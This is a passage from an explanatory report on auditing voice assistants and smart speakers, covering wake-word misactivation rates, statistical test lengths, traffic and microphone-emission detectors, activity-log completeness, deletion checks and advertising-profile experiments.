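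The studies disagree even more about the HomePod. Dubois and colleagues counted 51 misactivations in 134 hours, and Schönherr and colleagues counted 8 in 288 hours. Per hour of audio, the first rate is about 14 times the second. Neither paper explains this difference, which is far too large to be due to chance.

The replay rule can explain only part of the gap. Dubois and colleagues found that 17.7% of the HomePod's misactivations, or about nine, recurred in more than three-quarters of the runs. Those nine alone amount to 0.07 an hour, more than twice the 0.03 in the other study. A broken light sensor is unlikely, because Schönherr and colleagues kept checking that the HomePod responded to "Hey Siri". New software isn't an obvious explanation either, because Schönherr, Golla and colleagues' project page lists one HomePod trigger, "Hey Jerry", from December 2019, only weeks after the US tests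 began. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the shows, the room and the equipment, which no one has tested separately.

Results for Amazon's wake words also differed between the two studies. "Alexa" caused more misactivations than "Echo" in Schönherr and colleagues' study but was among the wake words that caused the fewest in the other. Even Dubois and colleagues' two laboratories, which were in different countries and used the same method, recorded mostly different misactivations. For most Amazon devices, none of the misactivations recorded in one country recurred in the other. The Google Home Mini had the largest overlap, with five. A rate from one laboratory is therefore a rough estimate at best, and comparing brands requires at least two laboratories.

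### How many hours are enough

The previous section's example of a talking bear, Bruno, ran for 50 hours in a laboratory without an improper upload. To find out how much a clean run proves, suppose that misactivations happen independently at an average rate of λ an hour. The probability of having none in H hours is then

P(none) = e^(−λH)

The 95% upper bound on the misactivation rate λ is the rate at which there is a 5% chance of no misactivations in H hours. Solving for λ gives ln(20)/H, or about 3/H. Fifty hours without a misactivation therefore support only the claim that Bruno misactivates less than 0.06 times an hour, or about twice a week in a home with 35 hours of speech a week.

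If Bruno's maker promised less than one misactivation a week in that home, the rate would have to be below 1/35 an hour. The auditor would need 3 × 35, or about 105, clean hours to support the promise. Any misactivation during the test makes the required time longer:

| Misactivations during the test | Hours needed to support "under one a week" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 105 |
| 1 | 166 |
| 2 | 220 |
| 3 | 271 |

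The auditor should fix the length of the test in advance, since otherwise they could keep testing until they got a good result. It also makes sense to plan for more than 105 hours. A bear whose true rate is one misactivation every two weeks is well within the promised limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 105 hours without a mistake.

When there are more misactivations, the auditor can give a range for the rate. Ten in 134 hours is 0.075 an hour, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.14. For the same family, that range is about one to five misactivations a week, so even a test as long as the one by Dubois and colleagues leaves a lot of uncertainty about a fairly good device.

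These calculations are valid only if each hour of testing contains new speech. Playing the same 35 hours three times gives 105 hours of testing but only 35 hours of distinct speech, and a phrase that activates the device once may do so every time. The bound also applies only to the kind of sound tested. Schönherr and colleagues played about six hours of noises without speech and saw no activations, which they took as a sign that noise is less likely to cause them. But by the same formula, six hours without an activation rule out only rates above 0.5 an hour, and most of their smart speakers activated less often than that on speech. Elsewhere in the study, a ringing phone in *New Girl* triggered the wake word "Amazon" and a car horn in *The Simpsons* triggered "Alexa".

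### Searching for phrases that sound like the wake word

Waiting for television to produce a mistake is slow, so Schönherr and colleagues also built a method to find likely triggers in a dictionary. It compares the sounds of a word with those of the wake word and counts the changes needed to turn one into the other. The distance is

L = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

where S is the number of sounds to substitute, D the number to delete, I the number to insert and N the number of sounds in the wake word. The factors s, d and i set the cost of each kind of change. After testing many combinations, the researchers settled on 1.46 for a substitution, 1.30 for a deletion and only 0.24 for an insertion. In other words, extra sounds hardly hide a wake word, but missing or altered ones do.

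"Alexa", for example, has six sounds, roughly *uh-l-e-k-s-uh*. Turning it into "collects" (*k-uh-l-e-k-t-s*) takes two insertions and one deletion, so the distance is (2 × 0.24 + 1.30)/6, or 0.30. A word that needed three substitutions would have a distance of 0.73, although the two words are equally close by a plain count of changes. The full method also gives each sound its own weight, since replacing one vowel with another should matter less than replacing it with a consonant.

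To tune the method, the researchers played 50,000 English words to the speakers in ten synthetic voices. They recorded 826 triggers and kept the 255 that similar sounds could plausibly explain. They then tested the method on wake words left out of the tuning. Of the 100 dictionary words it ranked closest to "Alexa", 24 activated the speaker, compared with 9 of the 100 ranked closest by a plain count. For "Computer", the method found 32 and the plain count found 17. The method did slightly worse for "Cortana", finding 10 compared with 13.

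Schönherr and colleagues then searched the dinner-party transcripts for phrases of one to three words and had the same synthetic voices say the closest matches to the wake words. "Fresh parmesan" set off "Amazon", "my cereal" set off "Hey Siri" and "all acts of" set off "Alexa". In total, 89 phrases set off Amazon's four wake words.

A list like this works well as a stress test. An auditor can play the same phrases before and after a software update and see whether the device has improved. But the list can't give an hourly rate of mistaken activations, which also depends on how often people say the phrases and how they say them.

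*Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant* (Siegert, 2021) tested how much the speaker's voice affects accidental activation. Siegert asked people to record the 89 phrases online, each of which had caused an accidental activation in at least one synthetic voice the year before. He kept 5,251 usable recordings from 76 people and played each one twice to a third-generation Echo Dot. Only 150 recordings, just under 3%, activated it. Amazon may have improved its detector in the meantime, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a phrase will activate a device whoever says it.

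The recordings of 22 people never activated the speaker, while some other people's activated it up to eight times. Siegert found no substantial effect of speaking speed, sex or recording quality, but intonation seemed to matter. In the recordings of "collects" that activated the Echo Dot, the pitch rose, and in the others it fell. He found that flatter speech caused fewer activations, although he had expected more because earlier research had associated it with talking to machines.

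The participants recorded single phrases on their own equipment, mostly laptops, and most weren't native speakers of English. The youngest was 17, so an auditor testing a toy would need separate recordings of children. Dubois and colleagues had a similar problem when they read captions aloud themselves and often couldn't reproduce the misactivation. The actor's voice, the music and the room all seemed to contribute to the original misactivations.

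### Counting mistakes in real homes

An auditor knows exactly what the device heard in a laboratory test, but in a home they usually have only the activity log, and the maker may have left activations out of it. An independent recorder can supply some of the missing information.

For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put Echo Dots in 15 homes for four weeks and attached a small recorder to each. A sensor started the recorder when the Echo's blue light came on, and the recorder stopped ten seconds after the light went off. The researchers then matched the recordings to Alexa's logs. Among 2,552 exchanges, they found 15 in which the Echo had activated when nobody meant it to, an average of one per home.

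That is far below the rates from television tests, but the two aren't directly comparable. Mahmood and colleagues counted exchanges rather than hours of speech, and one home's recorder malfunctioned. They had also switched on Follow Up Mode, so some of the 15 may not fit the strict definition of a misactivation. Participants also called the assistant "Alexis" 49 times, which the researchers classed as human errors because the users were addressing the device.

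Because the light starts the recorder, this design can't detect an activation that doesn't turn on the light. The recording also begins too late to capture the sound that set off the Echo. A continuous recorder with a short rolling buffer would solve both problems and could also measure the hours of speech, but it would be another always-listening device in the home. Mahmood and colleagues decided against continuous buffering to protect their participants' privacy.

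Participants reacted to only six of the 15 unintended activations (40%), so a study that relied on diaries or complaints could miss many of them.

Other researchers have used only the makers' logs. Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, asked 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers to listen to randomly chosen recordings from their own accounts. The owners identified 2.9% as noise or gibberish and 1.7% as television, music or other recorded audio. The true share of accidental recordings was probably higher, because the researchers had screened out clips that the assistants recognised as invalid, and an accidental recording of the owner's own conversation would have counted as a recording of the owner.

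Larger percentages can be misleading if they describe only failures. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) examines a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people. It has no wake word, and its microphone opens when the user touches the screen or when the assistant starts a conversation, for example to remind them to drink. Of the 3,030 different utterances studied that the assistant had failed to match to a request, 70.56% were unintended. But such failures made up only 6–7% of all requests. If the assistant got better at understanding genuine requests, the 70.56% would rise even if the number of accidental recordings stayed the same.

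The unintended utterances were also longer than clear requests, averaging 48 characters compared with 31, and they often contained fragments of background conversation. An auditor who only counts mistakes would miss this difference in length.

### Newer assistants and fewer wrong replies

Amazon and Google have since moved to assistants built on generative AI. Gizmodo's *Voice Assistants Are Begging for a Do-Over* describes the launch of Alexa+ and Gemini for Home alongside new speakers, including Amazon models with faster chips. No published study seems to have repeated the large playback tests on these assistants, so the hourly rates above describe products from 2019 and 2020. Faster chips might allow better wake-word detectors, but a more capable assistant doesn't necessarily have a better detector.

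Fewer interruptions from a newer device aren't good evidence that it activates by mistake less often. The filter that Saraswat and colleagues tested, for example, silently suppresses the reply to an activation it classifies as unintended, but only after software has transcribed the speech.

At the 0.90 setting, the memory of earlier mistakes cut the number of unintended activations that got past the filter from 976 to 776. The assistant still captured and transcribed 1,309 before filtering. A family would notice 200 fewer mistakes but be recorded just as often. Fewer unwanted replies could even make privacy worse, since people can at least tell from such a reply that the device has been listening.

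The filter learns from people's reactions, such as saying "stop" or "I didn't ask you", and stores patterns from earlier mistakes on the device. The patterns can include the type of background noise and how fast someone was speaking, but not raw audio or full transcripts. An auditor checking for data minimisation would have to count these patterns as data the device keeps.

A device that learns in this way is also harder to test. A loudspeaker playing *Riverdale* never tells the assistant to stop, so a laboratory might measure more wrong replies than a household would get after a few months of use. The auditor can reset the device before each round to measure its behaviour when new, then repeat the test on one that a household has used for a while. Both counts should include every activation and upload, whether or not the device replied.

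## Detecting microphone use and audio uploads from outside the device

A device can upload speech without replying, so an auditor can't rely on hearing a response. The easiest evidence to check is the device's light. An auditor who controls the home's router can also record how much encrypted data the device sends and where it goes, but reading that data requires control of the device or its encrypted connection. A probe held against the case can pick up the electrical signals that run the microphone, without relying on the network or the maker's software.

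### Filming the light

Dubois and colleagues fixed a camera above their smart speakers and used software to compare every frame with a picture of the speakers unlit. The position of the changed pixels showed which speaker had lit up, and the time until the light went off gave the length of the activation. The researchers checked each detection by eye and discarded those with other causes, such as a blinking red error light. Schönherr and colleagues instead taped a light sensor over each speaker's LED and used a webcam to check the results. Either method costs little, and one camera can cover a shelf of devices.

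A light is evidence of whether a device is sending audio only if the device always turns the light on first, and researchers have to establish that separately for each model. Schönherr and colleagues did so for the Echo by decrypting its traffic. For the other speakers, they could only compare the lights with patterns in traffic they couldn't decrypt, so their finding that Xiaomi's speaker appeared to upload near misses with its light off is an inference.

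They logged misactivations by watching the lights, so the four they counted for the Xiaomi speaker in 312 hours of English audio, including the dinner parties, leave out any uploads made while the lights were off.

The recording light on smart glasses is meant for bystanders, who have few other ways to tell that they are being recorded. Snap's Spectacles have a ring of LEDs and Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a "Capture LED", according to *Mind the Gap* (2026). *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025) examined YouTube videos by users of such glasses, who found the Ray-Ban light hard to notice by day and said many bystanders didn't know what it meant. One user reported that covering the light did not stop the recording. Meta may have changed the software since, but an auditor can check this in a minute by covering the light, starting a recording and looking for the file.

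### Setting a traffic threshold

Devices encrypt their uploads, but whoever runs the router can still record the size, time and destination of each packet. The difficulty is to tell packets that carry speech from the routine traffic a device sends all day. Dubois and colleagues did this by volume, in four steps for each speaker:

1. Ask the speaker a short question, such as the capital of Italy, at least 135 times, and note which servers it contacts every time.
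2. Leave the speaker alone for a week and find the busiest second of outgoing traffic to those servers. This is the highest background peak, B_max.
3. Find the busiest second in each 20-second recording of a question. The lowest of these values is the lowest activation peak, A_min.
4. Set the threshold X halfway between the two:

X = (A_min + B_max) / 2

For the Google Home Mini, the threshold is (50.5 + 41.7) / 2, or about 46 KB a second. Any second with more outgoing traffic than that counts as an activation.

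| Speaker | Highest background peak (KB/s) | Lowest activation peak (KB/s) | Threshold (KB/s) | Misactivations found by both camera and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home Mini | 41.7 | 50.5 | 46.1 | 100% |
| Echo Dot | 8.9 | 15.5 | 12.2 | 97.6% (3rd generation), 94.6% (2nd) |
| Invoke | 9.7 | 17.4 | 13.6 | 81.0% |
| HomePod | 145.9 | 6.9 | 76.4 | Almost none |

The method fails for the HomePod because its background peak is far higher than its weakest activation. With a threshold of 76 KB/s, the method misses an activation that peaks at 7 KB/s and flags a background burst of 146 KB/s as speech. No other threshold would work, because any threshold low enough to catch the weakest activation would also flag background traffic.

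A clear gap between the two peaks doesn't guarantee that traffic will reliably match the device's light. The Invoke's weakest activation was 79% above its background peak, compared with 21% for the Home Mini, yet the Invoke's traffic matched its light less often. One possible reason is that the researchers calibrated the method with complete questions, while a misactivation can send much less. In the study by Schönherr and colleagues, Microsoft's servers rejected nearly all of the Invoke's misactivations, and an upload that stops after a second or two may never reach the threshold. It would therefore make sense to calibrate with both real questions and phrases that only resemble the wake word.

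### When the light, the log and the traffic disagree

On the Amazon and Google speakers, Dubois and colleagues found that the camera footage and the activity log matched for 96.4% to 99.3% of misactivations, depending on the device. One log entry had no corresponding light. Four misactivations turned on the light but never appeared in the log, and for three of them the traffic also showed signs of an audio upload. The researchers couldn't tell whether the log left out recordings that the company had stored or the company had received audio without storing it.

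They concluded that such cases were too rare to suggest a significant risk of stealthy recording. That is reasonable if the concern is faulty products, but a deceptive maker could suppress both the light and the log entry, leaving no mismatch between them.

### LeakyPick

The threshold method needs a week of background traffic and more than a hundred questions for each model. In *LeakyPick*, Mitev, Pazii and colleagues (2020) built a detector that works on unfamiliar devices. It consists of a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer), a loudspeaker and a Wi-Fi adapter, and costs less than $40. The detector plays a sound, such as a wake word or a barking dog, and checks every nearby device for a change in traffic. Because it needs only packet sizes and hardware addresses, it could monitor a Wi-Fi network without joining it.

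The simpler of Mitev and colleagues' two tests measures how much data a device sends each second and reports audio if the rate stays above 23 kilobits (about 2.9 KB) a second for five seconds. On an Echo Dot, a Google Home, a HomePod and a Hive security hub, it detected 96% of audio uploads, with a false-positive rate of 4%. Requiring a sustained rate let them set the threshold at about a quarter of the one the other study used for the Echo Dot, and the test worked on the HomePod. But the five-second rule makes the test poor at detecting brief misactivations, since an Echo may upload for only a second or two before Amazon's servers reject a false wake.

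The other test compares traffic before and after the sound. LeakyPick records a minute of quiet and a minute in which it repeats a word every ten seconds, then sorts each minute's packets by size. A t-test gives a p-value for the difference between the two minutes, and a low value suggests that the device reacted. The best cut-off was 0.42 to 0.43, far more lenient than the usual 0.05. If the t-test's assumptions held, comparisons between two stretches of idle traffic would give a p-value below 0.42 about 42% of the time. Only 6% did, so the p-value is best understood as a score with a tuned cut-off.

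With that cut-off, LeakyPick detected 94% of uploads. Mitev and colleagues report this accuracy for eight devices, but the recordings came from the same four as in the simpler test. They also collected 52 days of traffic from smart speakers in three homes, using a light sensor to record when each speaker was active. On this traffic, the detection rate was 93% and the false-positive rate was 7%. A machine-learning classifier did about as well on devices it had been trained on, but one trained on Alexa's traffic had a precision of only about 35% on Siri's.

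A false-positive rate of 7% is a problem for continuous monitoring. LeakyPick compared half-minute windows, and a day has 2,880 of them. If the rate stayed the same in a quiet home, the detector would raise about 200 false alarms a day for each device.

Deliberate sounds make the test much more useful, because the auditor can repeat them. If the errors were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.07³, or about one in 3,000. The errors won't be fully independent, since an idle Alexa device sends small bursts every 20 seconds, medium ones every five minutes and large ones every ten hours. An auditor should vary the time between sounds so that they don't repeatedly coincide with these bursts.

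Mitev and colleagues also used the equipment to look for words that are mistaken for the wake word, and found 89 that repeatedly activated an Echo Dot. For that experiment, they watched the speaker's light ring instead of its traffic. Some of the words worked in Google's synthetic voice but not when a person said them.

### Reading the traffic

The amount of traffic can suggest that a device has sent audio, but only the decrypted contents can confirm it. A device and a server agree on secret keys at the start of each encrypted connection. To decrypt the traffic, an auditor can copy these keys from inside the device or place a computer called a proxy between the device and the server. The proxy poses as the server, which works only if the device accepts the proxy's certificate.

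To decrypt their Echo's traffic, Schönherr and colleagues gained access to the device with a method other researchers had published, then added software that saved the secret keys for every connection to a file. A standard network tool could then use the keys to decrypt the traffic they had recorded. The decrypted traffic showed that Amazon's servers also requested the names of songs the speaker was playing, a list of paired Bluetooth devices and the Wi-Fi network in use, none of which could have been learned by measuring traffic volume.

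Opening a device mainly takes skilled labour, and a method that works on one model may not work on the next. The Echo in this study dated from February 2017. Even an opened device can become harder to read. The Echo's list of known commercials contained plain descriptions until May 2020. After that, Amazon stored only hashes, which are strings of characters that don't reveal the original text.

*Your Echos are Heard* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) used a custom router to see which servers an ordinary Echo contacted, but the router couldn't decrypt the traffic. The researchers therefore built an imitation Echo, running Amazon's software kit for Alexa on a Raspberry Pi, and captured its data before encryption. This is a cheap way to learn what Alexa sends, but it can't prove what a shop-bought Echo sends, because the two may run different software. A maker could solve this by designing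 its device to let auditors read the traffic.

Decrypted data can reveal what people said even if it contains no audio file. *From Sound to Occupancy* (2026) examined sensors that use sound to detect whether people are in a room. Such a sensor can send a series of numbers describing the sound's energy in each frequency band instead of sending audio. An attacker could identify the speaker from these numbers with 98.2% accuracy and recover 94.3% of the words spoken, compared with the 94.5% that the speech recogniser Whisper recovered from clean audio.

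A maker that sent such data could truthfully say that no audio leaves the device. An auditor who finds unfamiliar data in the traffic should therefore try to rebuild speech from it. Processing the sound further before sending it gives only partial protection. When the sensor sent the output of a neural network trained for its task, speaker identification fell to 76.8%.

### Sensing the microphone itself

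All of these methods can miss a microphone that records without sending anything. *TickTock* (Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues, 2022) looks instead for the microphone's clock signal, a steady electrical pulse that a digital microphone needs to time its measurements of sound. The microphone records when the clock runs at roughly 1–4.8 MHz (million pulses a second) and sleeps when it runs below 0.25 MHz. The cables and connectors that carry the pulse leak a weak radio signal, which a probe on the outside of the case can detect.

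The team first had to find the right frequency and location for each model. They moved the probe over the case with the microphone on and then off, looking for a frequency that appeared only when it was on. They then searched for the spot with the strongest leak, which may measure only a few square centimetres. After that, the device could be monitored from that one spot. TickTock recognises the clock partly by its harmonics, which are signals at multiples of the main frequency. Harmonics matter because the main frequency was missing from more than 60% of the successful detections.

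The method worked on 27 of 30 laptops. On those 27, it detected the microphone in 99.6% of readings taken while the microphone was recording and in none taken while it was off. The three laptops it failed on were all MacBooks, whose aluminium cases and short cables may weaken the leak. The radio receiver cost $140. In a comparison of receivers, this model detected 99.7% of recordings, while a $40 one detected only 67.6%.

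Those results came from laptops that weren't playing sound. On 20 of the 27, playing audio switched on the same clock signal, so TickTock falsely detected recording. The problem was much less common on laptops released from 2019 onwards, but it matters for a smart speaker or a talking toy, which plays sound every time it answers.

TickTock also reports that the microphone is off if it detects the right frequency along with other, unexplained ones. This prevents false alarms for a laptop owner, but an auditor trying to confirm that a microphone is off needs to count any uncertain reading as unresolved instead.

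On always-listening devices, the method has a more basic limitation. The microphone has to run all the time to hear the wake word, and its clock signal is the same whether the software discards the sound or saves it. Ramesh and colleagues therefore didn't compare idle speakers with recording ones. They compared eight smart speakers and similar devices with the microphone muted and unmuted:

| Result | Devices |
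|---|---|
| Clock signal only when unmuted | Facebook Portal Mini, Google Nest Hub (2nd generation) |
| Clock-like signal in both states | Google Home Mini, HomePod Mini, Lenovo Smart Clock, Mi Smart Clock |
| No usable signal found | Echo Show 5 (2nd generation), Google Nest Mini |

The four devices in the middle row probably mute the microphone in software, so their owners have to trust the software to ignore the sound. The result doesn't show that the devices recorded anything while muted. Muting in software would contradict a promise like Amazon's that the microphone "cannot receive power", but not a promise that the assistant won't respond. The test can't show whether the microphones in the last row's two devices were on or off, because a microphone with a well-shielded clock would give the same result as one that was off.

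The Home Mini's signal was at 0.768 MHz, which falls in a low-power range that some microphones offer for wake-word detection. If a device used that range while waiting and a faster clock while recording a request, a probe could tell waiting from recording, though the team didn't test this.

### Later detectors

*DeHiREC* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2023) later extended electrical sensing from laptops to hidden voice recorders with no network connection. The system sends out a radio signal that changes the current in a recorder's analogue-to-digital converter, the circuit that turns sound into numbers, and checks whether the recorder's own emissions change in response. It found all 13 recorders tested, with an overall success rate of 92% at 20 centimetres. The maximum range was half a metre, and the system used laboratory-grade equipment.

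DeHiREC could tell recording from standby because the recorders' converters gave off an extra signal only while recording. A smart speaker waiting for its wake word is already converting sound, so this difference may not appear. DeHiREC would be more useful for finding an undisclosed recorder, or for checking a toy that is supposed to listen only while a child holds a button.

*SpyDir* (2026) describes a system that uses a set of antennas to locate a hidden device from its emissions. It works on any device that is switched on, even one that isn't transmitting. It can help an auditor find a device that nobody has mentioned, but the location doesn't show whether the device is saving sound.

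The emissions that help auditors are also a privacy risk. Onishi, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that an eavesdropper with a standard radio receiver can recover sound from the radio signals that digital microphones leak. Makers therefore have good reason to shield their microphones, but better shielding would also make methods like TickTock less effective.

### Speech that leaves as text

The traffic thresholds assume that speech leaves the home as sound. A device that transcribes speech first can send far less. The television shows that Dubois and colleagues played contained an average of 131 words a minute. Allowing six bytes for each word and the space after it, a transcript needs

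131 × 6 / 60 ≈ 13 bytes a second

The Echo Dot's threshold of about 12,000 bytes a second is about 900 times the rate needed to send speech as text, and LeakyPick's lower threshold is about 220 times that rate. A speaker could therefore transcribe everything said in a room and send the text as people spoke without reaching either threshold. Three Echo models could process requests on the device until March 2025, so ordinary home hardware can do some speech recognition, although transcribing conversation all day would take more computing power.

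The text would also be hard to spot in a device's normal traffic. For *Quantitative Privacy Analysis of Amazon Echo Devices Through Network Traffic Monitoring*, Omosekeji (2025) recorded 168 hours of an Echo's traffic and found that it sent 151 KB an hour while idle. An hour's transcript is about 47 KB. The device could store that transcript and send it in four seconds without exceeding 12 KB a second.

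An auditor might still find the extra data by comparing totals instead of peaks. Suppose that a speaker's idle traffic varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 30 KB. The auditor plays speech for eight hours and leaves the room silent for another eight. The standard error of the difference between the two hourly averages is then

30 × √(2/8) = 15 KB

An extra 47 KB an hour would be about three standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. But compression would shrink the transcript, and a summary could be much smaller. If the device sent only 500 bytes an hour, the auditor would need about 65,000 hours (more than seven years) of speech and as many of silence to get equally strong evidence. To detect uploads that small, the auditor has to read the traffic or the device's software.

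### Uploads that wait

A device can also store speech and send it later. Mitev and colleagues excluded this case, partly because many cheap devices have little storage. They assumed that a voice assistant sends audio immediately so that it can answer quickly. That is reasonable for ordinary requests, but not for recordings that a maker collects for some other purpose.

The playback tests by Dubois and colleagues would probably have missed a speaker that saved audio to permanent storage and uploaded it later. The researchers recorded traffic only while an episode was playing. Between episodes, they switched the speakers off, turned them on again and waited 90 seconds. A speaker could have uploaded saved audio during that wait, when nobody was recording the traffic.

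A delayed audio upload is much larger than a delayed text upload. At 23 kilobits a second, an hour of speech takes up about 10 MB, as much as an idle Echo sends in almost three days. To find a delayed audio upload, the auditor can record all outgoing traffic for several days after the last speech test and compare the total with the same number of days before that test. Alexa devices normally send a large burst about every ten hours, so a single burst doesn't prove a delayed upload.

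The auditor also has to make sure all the traffic passes through the monitored router. Smart glasses may send recordings through a paired phone, and a toy with its own mobile connection wouldn't need the home's Wi-Fi.

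## Checking what happens to recordings after upload

Once a recording reaches the maker's servers, outsiders can test only indirectly what happens to it. An auditor can compare the activity log with events they timed themselves, ask the company for the data it holds, delete that data and ask again, or tell the device something distinctive and watch for signs that someone has used that information.

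### Is the log complete?

To find gaps in the activity log, the auditor needs a separate list of what should be in it. One way to make this list is to ask the device questions such as "What is 417 plus 6?" at several hundred random times, using a different number each time, and write down when each question was asked. The auditor can then use the number to match a question to its log entry, even if the entry appears hours late. After a few days, the auditor counts the questions with no entry.

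If all *n* questions appear in the log, the 95% upper bound on the share of requests it omits is about 3/*n*, by the same reasoning as for hours without a misactivation. Finding all of 300 questions therefore supports the claim that the log omits fewer than 1% of such requests.

Clear questions are the activations a maker is most likely to log properly, so misactivations and interrupted requests need a separate count, with times taken from a camera or the network traffic, as in Dubois and colleagues' study. Nobody seems to have published a larger test of log completeness since.

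### Asking for the data, then deleting it

A subject access request, a legal request for the personal data a company holds about someone, can reveal more than the log. Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, asked Amazon for the data on ten accounts they had created, each with its own Echo. On each of nine accounts, they installed and talked to add-on skills from a single category, such as fashion or dating. The tenth was a control with no skills.

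The researchers requested the data three days after installing the skills, and again 8 and 31 days after talking to them. Amazon took about 12 days on average to provide the advertising interests it had inferred. After installation alone, it listed electronics and do-it-yourself tools as interests of the health-and-fitness account. After the conversations, it listed fashion and beauty for the fashion account and home and kitchen products for the smart-home account.

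The last set of files from Amazon listed no advertising interests for five accounts, and asking again did not produce them. One of the five was the health-and-fitness account, for which Amazon had listed interests twice before. A file missing from a company's response is therefore weak evidence that the company doesn't hold that data.

An auditor can use access requests to test deletion in four steps:

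1. Tell the device something with an invented name in it, such as "My goldfish is called Plimbolo", and check that the recording appears in the log.
2. Request the account's data and note every file that contains the recording, the name or a label such as "pet owner".
3. Delete the recording with the maker's own controls.
4. Wait until the stated deletion period has passed, then request the data again.

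Testers should run the same steps on a second account but skip the deletion. If references to the goldfish disappear from both accounts' files, the company may have changed what it includes in its responses.

Suppose the talking bear Bruno, whose maker promises to delete audio within a day, hears about Plimbolo on Monday. If the recording is in the files the maker compiles for an access request a week later, the maker has broken its promise. If only the transcript is there, the promise about audio still holds. If neither is there, the maker may still have a copy, because the software that gathers data for access requests may search the same databases as the software that deletes it, and both would then miss a copy stored elsewhere.

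### Planting interests in Alexa accounts

Access requests depend on the company's cooperation, while evidence from advertising comes partly from other companies. Iqbal and colleagues used advertising because they could learn so little from network traffic. Of the 450 skills they tested, 446 contacted Amazon's servers and only two contacted servers belonging to the skill's own developer. Any further sharing would mostly happen between servers, without passing through the user's router.

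Many websites auction their advertising space while a page loads. With a method called header bidding, the bids pass through the visitor's browser. The researchers logged a browser into each Amazon account, visited the same 200 header bidding sites in each browser at the same time, and recorded the bids. Advertisers tend to bid more for a visitor they know something about, so higher bids for an account suggest that information about it has spread.

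The team made six rounds of visits after installing the skills and found no discernible difference between the accounts. They made 25 more rounds after talking to the skills. The table compares the bids from those 25 rounds, per thousand views, with the interests in Amazon's files. The p-values are for the comparison with the control, corrected for nine comparisons.

| Account's theme | Interests in Amazon's files | Median bid | Mean bid | Adjusted p-value |
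|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | Yes | 0.090 | 0.403 | 0.040 |
| Smart home | Yes | 0.071 | 0.218 | 0.225 |
| Health and fitness | Yes | 0.057 | 0.310 | 0.225 |
| Navigation and trips | No | 0.099 | 0.255 | 0.015 |
| Connected car | No | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.026 |
| Dating | No | 0.099 | 0.198 | 0.030 |
| Pets | No | 0.156 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| Religion | No | 0.120 | 0.323 | 0.030 |
| Wine and drinks | No | 0.065 | 0.313 | 0.225 |
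| Control | No | 0.030 | 0.153 | – |

Six accounts attracted significantly higher bids than the control, but Amazon's files listed interests for only one of them. The two methods detect different things, so an auditor who used only one would have missed much of what the other found.

The study's best-known figure, that advertisers bid up to 30 times as much, compares the highest bids for the health-and-fitness account with the mean bid for the control. The mean bid for the health-and-fitness account was only about twice the control's, and the difference between the two sets of bids wasn't statistically significant.

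A bigger weakness is that all nine comparisons use the same control account. If that account attracted low bids for some unrelated reason, every other account would look more valuable. The control didn't stand out in the rounds before the conversations, which makes this less likely. The control's Echo also received no skill commands, so the higher bids might reflect the use of skills in general rather than an interest in, say, pets.

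The ads were harder to interpret. Amazon advertised a dehumidifier seven times to the health-and-fitness account, which had a skill about air quality, and to no other account. But it also advertised its Kindle reader 14 times to the religion account alone, for no apparent reason. An auditor who searches thousands of ads for a match will probably find one by chance.

Forty-one other companies matched their browser identifiers with Amazon's, a practice called cookie syncing that helps advertisers recognise the same person. 9to5Mac reported this as the sharing of Alexa voice interactions with up to 41 advertising partners, which goes further than the evidence. The companies sent identifiers to Amazon, but Amazon sent none to them. These partners bid more than other advertisers on most accounts, but their mean bid was also three times that of other advertisers on the control account, which had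 no skill use to share.

Amazon said the research rested on "inaccurate inferences or speculation". IAPP's *Class-action lawsuit alleges Amazon's Alexa uses voice commands to send targeted ads* (2022), which describes a suit that customers based on the study, reports that Amazon did confirm that it uses customers' commands to select ads. Iqbal and colleagues had found no clear statement of this use in Amazon's policies, but Amazon added one to its Alexa privacy pages after they released their results. So the main finding, that Amazon used Alexa interactions for advertising, no longer depends on the bids.

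### Profiles at Google, Amazon and Apple

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Privacy*, extended the method to Google Assistant and Siri. According to Northeastern University's *Your voice assistant is profiling you*, the researchers created accounts for invented people, recorded themselves asking questions that suited each one and replayed the recordings to the assistants. They ran 1,171 experiments with nearly 25,000 queries over 20 months. For Google, they gave the invented people traits that the company uses as labels, such as marital status, income and home ownership, then requested each account's data to see which labels Google had assigned.

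Google assigned labels to new accounts before anyone had used the accounts, typically marking the user as a homeowner in a relationship, with a moderate or high income, a large employer and no children. An auditor who asked a new account's speaker about mortgages and then found the label "homeowner" would wrongly conclude that the label came from those questions. An unused control account would reveal the mistake. An even better test would be to ask the speaker questions that suggest a trait contradicting the default, such as being a parent.

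Google's labels were also often wrong after the questions were asked. Google correctly labelled married people 70% of the time, but people in a relationship only 10% of the time. Alexa's profiling was simpler, in that Amazon's website later recommended products related to those someone had asked Alexa about.

Apple told the researchers that it had no data on them, so they had nothing to compare with the traits they had planted. David Choffnes, one of the researchers, rightly concluded that "we can't say that they are not doing profiling".

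Iqbal and colleagues ran their experiments in 2021 and 2022, and the study of the three assistants also predates Gemini for Home and Alexa+. No one seems to have repeated either study on the newer assistants. The closest later work is *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), which tested AI assistants that run in a web browser. The researchers revealed a user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests, then checked whether the assistants' answers reflected them. In one test, which revealed these details through searches, the assistant Sider showed signs of having picked up all five. A similar test would suit a speaker or toy that remembers earlier conversations, but it would detect only what the assistant uses in its replies.

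### A planted-interest experiment for Bruno

Bruno's maker promises to share nothing with advertisers. To test this, an auditor could buy 20 bears and set up each with a new parent account, a new email address, a separate browser and its own IP address. Nobody would use these accounts for anything else.

The auditor picks a topic that wouldn't otherwise come up, such as keeping an aquarium, and randomly assigns ten bears to hear 30 questions about it. The ten control bears hear 30 questions about planets, in the same voices and at the same times, so the two groups differ only in what people say to them.

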